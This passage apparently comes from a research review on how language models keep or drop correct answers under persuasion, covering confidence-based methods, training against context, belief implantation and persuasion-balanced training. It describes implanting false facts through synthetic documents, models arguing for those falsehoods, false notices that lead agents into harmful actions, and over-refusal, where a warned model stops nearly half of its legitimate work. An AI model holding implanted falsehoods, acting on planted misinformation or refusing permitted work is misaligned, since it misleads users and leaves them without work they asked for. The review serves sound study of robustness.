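A simplified calculation connects this competition to confidence. A model gives each possible answer a score and then converts the scores into probabilities, so the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores. If there is only one rival, 99% confidence means that the right answer's score is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. At 99.9%, the lead is about 6.9. The text's effect adds to this difference, as in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, so the model switches to the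 rival answer when the text shifts the difference toward it by more than the lead.

In the earlier example, the message shifted the difference by 0.95 for the first fact and 6.1 for the second. A shift of 6.1 would overturn a fact held at 99% but not one held at 99.9%.

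## Can confidence be used to make a model keep its correct answers?

Researchers have made models keep more of their correct answers, both by using confidence and by training them to retain facts more securely. The largest gains come from training. No experiment has clearly separated the effect of confidence from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

Comparing facts cannot show whether confidence causes a model to keep its correct answers, which is why interventions matter. A model may keep the answers it is confident in because the facts are famous or because the alternatives are implausible. If confidence itself makes the difference, a model that can use its confidence should switch to wrong answers less often. Teaching a model the links between related facts should also help if those links are what make it keep its answers.

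### Showing the model its own confidence

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tried the most direct approach, which they call Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG). After each reply, they calculate the model's confidence as the length-normalised probability of "The correct answer: X", the same measure used in the later study of nine reasoning models. They write this number into the conversation beside the reply, without changing the model's weights, so that the model sees both when the next challenge arrives.

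The test of CARG used GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions and eight challenges in random order. Average accuracy over the eight rounds was 74.8% with CARG and 71.3% without it. With CARG, accuracy barely declined, from 75.4% in the first round to 74.1% in the eighth. GPT-4o's accuracy before any challenge was about 78%, so if every run started there, CARG roughly halved the average loss of accuracy.

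CARG's gain may not come from the confidence scores themselves. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a system message that set up a friendly interaction, its accuracy averaged about 64%. That change is twice as large as CARG's gain, and the message contained no information about confidence. A high number beside every answer might likewise work as general encouragement for the model to keep its answers.

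Random scores are a good control for this. In their later study of reasoning models, Li, Krishnan and Padman report that CARG failed and that random scores worked better than measured ones. They attribute the failure to the overconfidence that long reasoning produces. At least for those models, the benefit did not come from telling the model which answers were secure.

### Calibrating confidence at every turn

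Answer probability becomes less reliable once someone has argued with the model, so CARG may pass on a misleading number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct this unreliability in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They measure miscalibration with ECE@T, the ordinary calibration error calculated only from the replies at turn T.

Measuring calibration error separately for each turn matters because underconfidence in one turn can cancel out overconfidence in another. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9 in the first turn and 0.7 in the second. With equal numbers of replies in each turn, the pooled calibration error is 0, but the error in each turn is 0.1.

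For Llama 3.1 8B, one persuasive message raised the calibration error of answer probability by 20.0 points on TriviaQA, 14.2 on SciQ (science questions) and 10.3 on Natural Questions. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

Their calibrator, MTCal, is a small two-layer neural network that reads the average of the model's last hidden states and outputs a confidence. The training has three steps:

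1. Sort the replies at each turn into groups by answer probability.
2. Calculate the accuracy of each group.
3. Train the network to output, for each reply, the accuracy of its group, by minimising the squared difference.

The language model itself stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues used 800 questions from each dataset for training and 1,000 for testing. They replied to each answer with a randomly chosen challenge for up to five turns, stopping if the model changed its answer.

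The table compares MTCal with answer probability calculated from the original question and the current answer, with the rest of the conversation removed. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points, apparently for TriviaQA:

| Model and measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer probability | 7.56 | 8.13 | 8.25 | 7.00 | 9.42 |
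| Llama 3.1 8B, MTCal | 5.04 | 2.31 | 5.91 | 5.01 | 6.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer probability | 23.58 | 24.65 | 23.20 | 20.38 | 22.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MTCal | 7.72 | 3.05 | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, answer probability | 9.17 | 10.28 | 10.95 | 11.34 | 10.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MTCal | 9.33 | 10.15 | 1.59 | 3.20 | 2.08 |

The paper claims that MTCal's error stays below 10 points throughout, but one table lists 10.15 for Gemma. Another table lists 9.15 for what seems to be the same result.

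MTCal usually does best, but removing the conversation also eliminates much of the error for Llama. The second-turn error of Llama's answer probability was 26.41 points with the conversation included and 8.13 without it. This fits the explanation that answers already in the conversation get a high probability because they are easy to copy. A researcher who needs a usable score in the middle of a conversation could therefore start with the current answer's probability given only the question.

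MTCal can have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, but they report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal lowered it from 22.2 to 20.0, on a scale where a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 25. This improvement is much smaller than the one in calibration.

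In one of their examples, Llama names Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king, and MTCal's confidence score rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model repeats the name under pressure. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, the score falls to 0.44. The rise is appropriate because Henry IV is the right answer. But Tran found that some models also keep repeating errors when asked many times to reconsider, and a score that rises with repetition could rise for those errors too.

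### Using confidence to choose the words

ConfChat, the second part of the work by Zhang and colleagues, uses MTCal's confidence while the model is writing. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens, asks MTCal for a confidence in each, and combines the two numbers:

score = 0.4 × token probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

In the first turn, ConfChat picks the token with the highest score. In later turns, it also scores the candidates that the model would have considered if it had seen only the original question. If a token appears in both lists of candidates, its two scores are added together.

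An invented example shows the effect. A user has just insisted that Australia's capital is Sydney:

| Token | Probability, first turn | MTCal confidence, first turn | Score, first turn | Probability, now | MTCal confidence, now | Score, now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

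On the current scores alone, the model would write "Sydney". Adding the first-turn scores restores "Canberra".

But MTCal is not needed in this example. Adding only the token probabilities gives 1.15 for "Can" and 0.76 for "Sydney", so the right answer still scores higher. ConfChat in effect counts the model's answer from before the persuasion again at every turn, which could explain much of its benefit. Comparing ConfChat with a version that adds the first-turn probabilities but leaves out the calibrator would test this.

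Zhang and colleagues compared ConfChat with CARG and with a system message that warns the model about malicious users. On Llama 3.1 8B, both confidence-based methods kept accuracy higher than the warning did, and ConfChat did best. They plot accuracy for each turn, but the only gain they state as a number is an average of 1.30% in the first turn, before anyone has challenged the model, so it doesn't measure resistance to misinformation. ConfChat is slow because it calculates confidence for five candidates at every step, and it needs access to the model's hidden states.

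### Training answers to ignore their context

Structure-Aware Training changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues, who devised NCB, tested it on 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B could not answer at first. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers about the new facts, until it usually answers them correctly.
2. Make two copies. Freeze one as the teacher and keep training the other, the student.
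3. Give the teacher a question with no context and record the probabilities of its possible answers.
4. Give the student the same question after a passage of text. Some passages discuss related facts, and others are unrelated web pages.
5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This divergence is nearly the same as Du and colleagues' persuasion score, but with the two distributions swapped, so the method directly trains the model to be less affected by context.

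Xu and colleagues compared the result with two simpler kinds of training. One used only the paraphrased questions and answers, and the other used questions and answers that drew on supporting evidence. All figures are percentages:

| Test | No training | Paraphrases | Supporting evidence | Structure-Aware Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without pressure | 4.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Peer pressure | 8.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
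| Source authority | 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| Average under pressure | 6.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 60.6 |

With 100 facts, the gap between 60.6% and 33.4% is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the student's gain may come from extra training, since it started from the finished paraphrase model and was then trained on another 30,000 examples. Its training passages did not argue for false answers, which makes its improvement against direct contradiction more impressive.

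Xu and colleagues say that their method reduces the loss of accuracy by approximately 30% compared with the best baseline, but this doesn't match their table. Under pressure, their structure-aware model lost 32.4 points. The model trained on supporting evidence lost 52.0, a difference of 19.6 points, or 38%. The paraphrase model lost 61.5, a difference of 29.1 points, or 47%. The 30% figure fits only if it means percentage points and refers to the paraphrase model, which was the worse of the two baselines under pressure. As a relative reduction, 30% understates the result.

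The experiment is good evidence that training can make a fact harder to overturn, but weaker evidence that links to related facts provide the protection. Xu and colleagues do not report whether training raised the NCB of the new facts, or how well the student would have done with unrelated web pages alone. The student may have learned only to ignore any text that comes before these 100 questions.

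The taught facts also remained fairly fragile. In the main NCB test, the same model kept 74% and 79% accuracy even on poorly connected facts from its ordinary training, though the amount of pressure may have differed.

### How firmly do implanted facts hold?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly models hold facts that researchers have implanted on purpose. The facts were false, so the persuader in their debates argued for the truth. They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods:

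- A system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20, told the model about the false fact.
- A program called AlphaEdit changed the weights associated with particular statements.
- Synthetic document finetuning trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The documents gave background, supporting reasons and consequences for the false fact. The model trained on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F also used that temperature when it wrote oven software or considered bakery safety rules.

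Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling each one that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood for four turns. The models trained on documents usually kept their false answers and often tried to convince Claude that it was wrong. Models that had the falsehood only in a prompt often gave it up. AlphaEdit did not reliably implant facts.

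When Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, letting it reason longer, up to 1,200 tokens, barely changed how often it gave the false answer.

Training on documents worked best for plausible claims, such as recent events that the model had no reason to doubt, and worst for implausible ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. This supports the idea that related knowledge protects a fact, because the most fragile falsehoods were those that conflicted most with what the model already knew. The success of the documents is less specific evidence for this idea, because training on them differed from prompting in the amount of text and in changing the weights, as well as in the links the documents provided.

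The study also used a standard linear probe, trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The probe classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from the documents. But only the facts from the documents reliably survived a challenge, so a high reading on such a probe does not show that a fact will survive one.

### The cost of keeping confident errors

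The models that held on to false facts had the kind of resistance that the other methods try to create. Methods that protect confident answers, or that make a model ignore context when it answers, also protect confident errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their training could make a model keep wrong information despite corrective evidence.

Calibration alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers that it gives with 90% confidence. If it never changes its answers, it ends with 90 right. If it always adopts the user's answer, it ends with 60 right when the user is right 60% of the time, and 99 when the user is right 99% of the time. Whether the model should change its answer therefore depends on how reliable the user is, which neither CARG nor ConfChat estimates.

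The tests in both studies would also have missed most of the harm done when a model rejects valid corrections. The challenges expressed doubt or suggested an alternative that was meant to be wrong, so a model that refused every correction could still do well.

### Training models to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces Persuasion-Balanced Training, which trains models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. The paper tests for both, but on models that are now old.

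The training data came from two small models debating trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, so each debate branched like a tree. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. When two replies at the same place in a debate had different scores, they became a training example in which the higher-scoring reply was preferred. Half of the examples rewarded resisting a wrong answer, and the other half rewarded accepting a right one.

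Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Misled on Farm (lower is better) | Kept a right answer when offered a wrong one | Adopted a right answer when holding a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 85.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 15.1 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
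| Balanced | 22.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training to resist looks best on Farm, which contains only misinformation, but the resulting model accepted just 13.7% of corrections (last column). In the balanced test, it also kept right answers no better than the untrained model, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training improved both results.

It also worked when the challenge didn't suggest another answer. When the challenge was "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%.

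Balanced training sometimes involved a trade-off. Mistral 7B kept more right answers after it (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted fewer corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%). The balanced test used debates generated in the same way as the training data, which probably favours the method, although the improvement on Farm shows that the benefit carries over to other questions.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer. They fitted a regression with six predictors, including the entropy of 20 sampled answers and how confident each side sounded. Only the log probabilities of the model's current answer and of the alternative were significant. Together, these two predictors classified 95.9% of cases correctly, compared with 96.4% for all six.

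The two weights were equal and opposite (0.36 and −0.36), so the prediction depended on the difference between the log probabilities, which is the log odds of one answer against the other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the pattern as the model adopting whichever answer it finds more likely. This is close to the idea that a model keeps an answer if that answer is sufficiently more likely than a particular alternative, whose probability a single confidence score does not include.

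The 95.9% accuracy may overstate how well the regression can forecast the model's answers. If the probabilities were measured with the debate already in the model's context, the regression was largely picking up the answer the model was about to give. The model was also trained to weigh answers this way, so the result may not apply to models without that training.

Kanaan and colleagues also made their test two-sided by pairing each false notice with a legitimate one. One of their interventions resembles CARG because it reminded the model of its earlier credibility rating before the model acted. With this reminder, the rate of harmful actions fell from 83% to 56% in Gemma 2 9B and from 29% to 11% in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but stayed at 99% in Qwen3-14B.

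Kanaan and colleagues also measured how a simple warning about misinformation affected legitimate requests:

| Model | Harmful actions, before and after the warning | Legitimate actions, before and after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

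Gemini took the fewest harmful actions after the warning, but it also stopped carrying out almost half of the legitimate requests it had handled before. Gemma 2 27B stopped taking 28% of its harmful actions and only 7% of its legitimate ones, so the warning made it more selective, although it still acted on more than half of the false notices.
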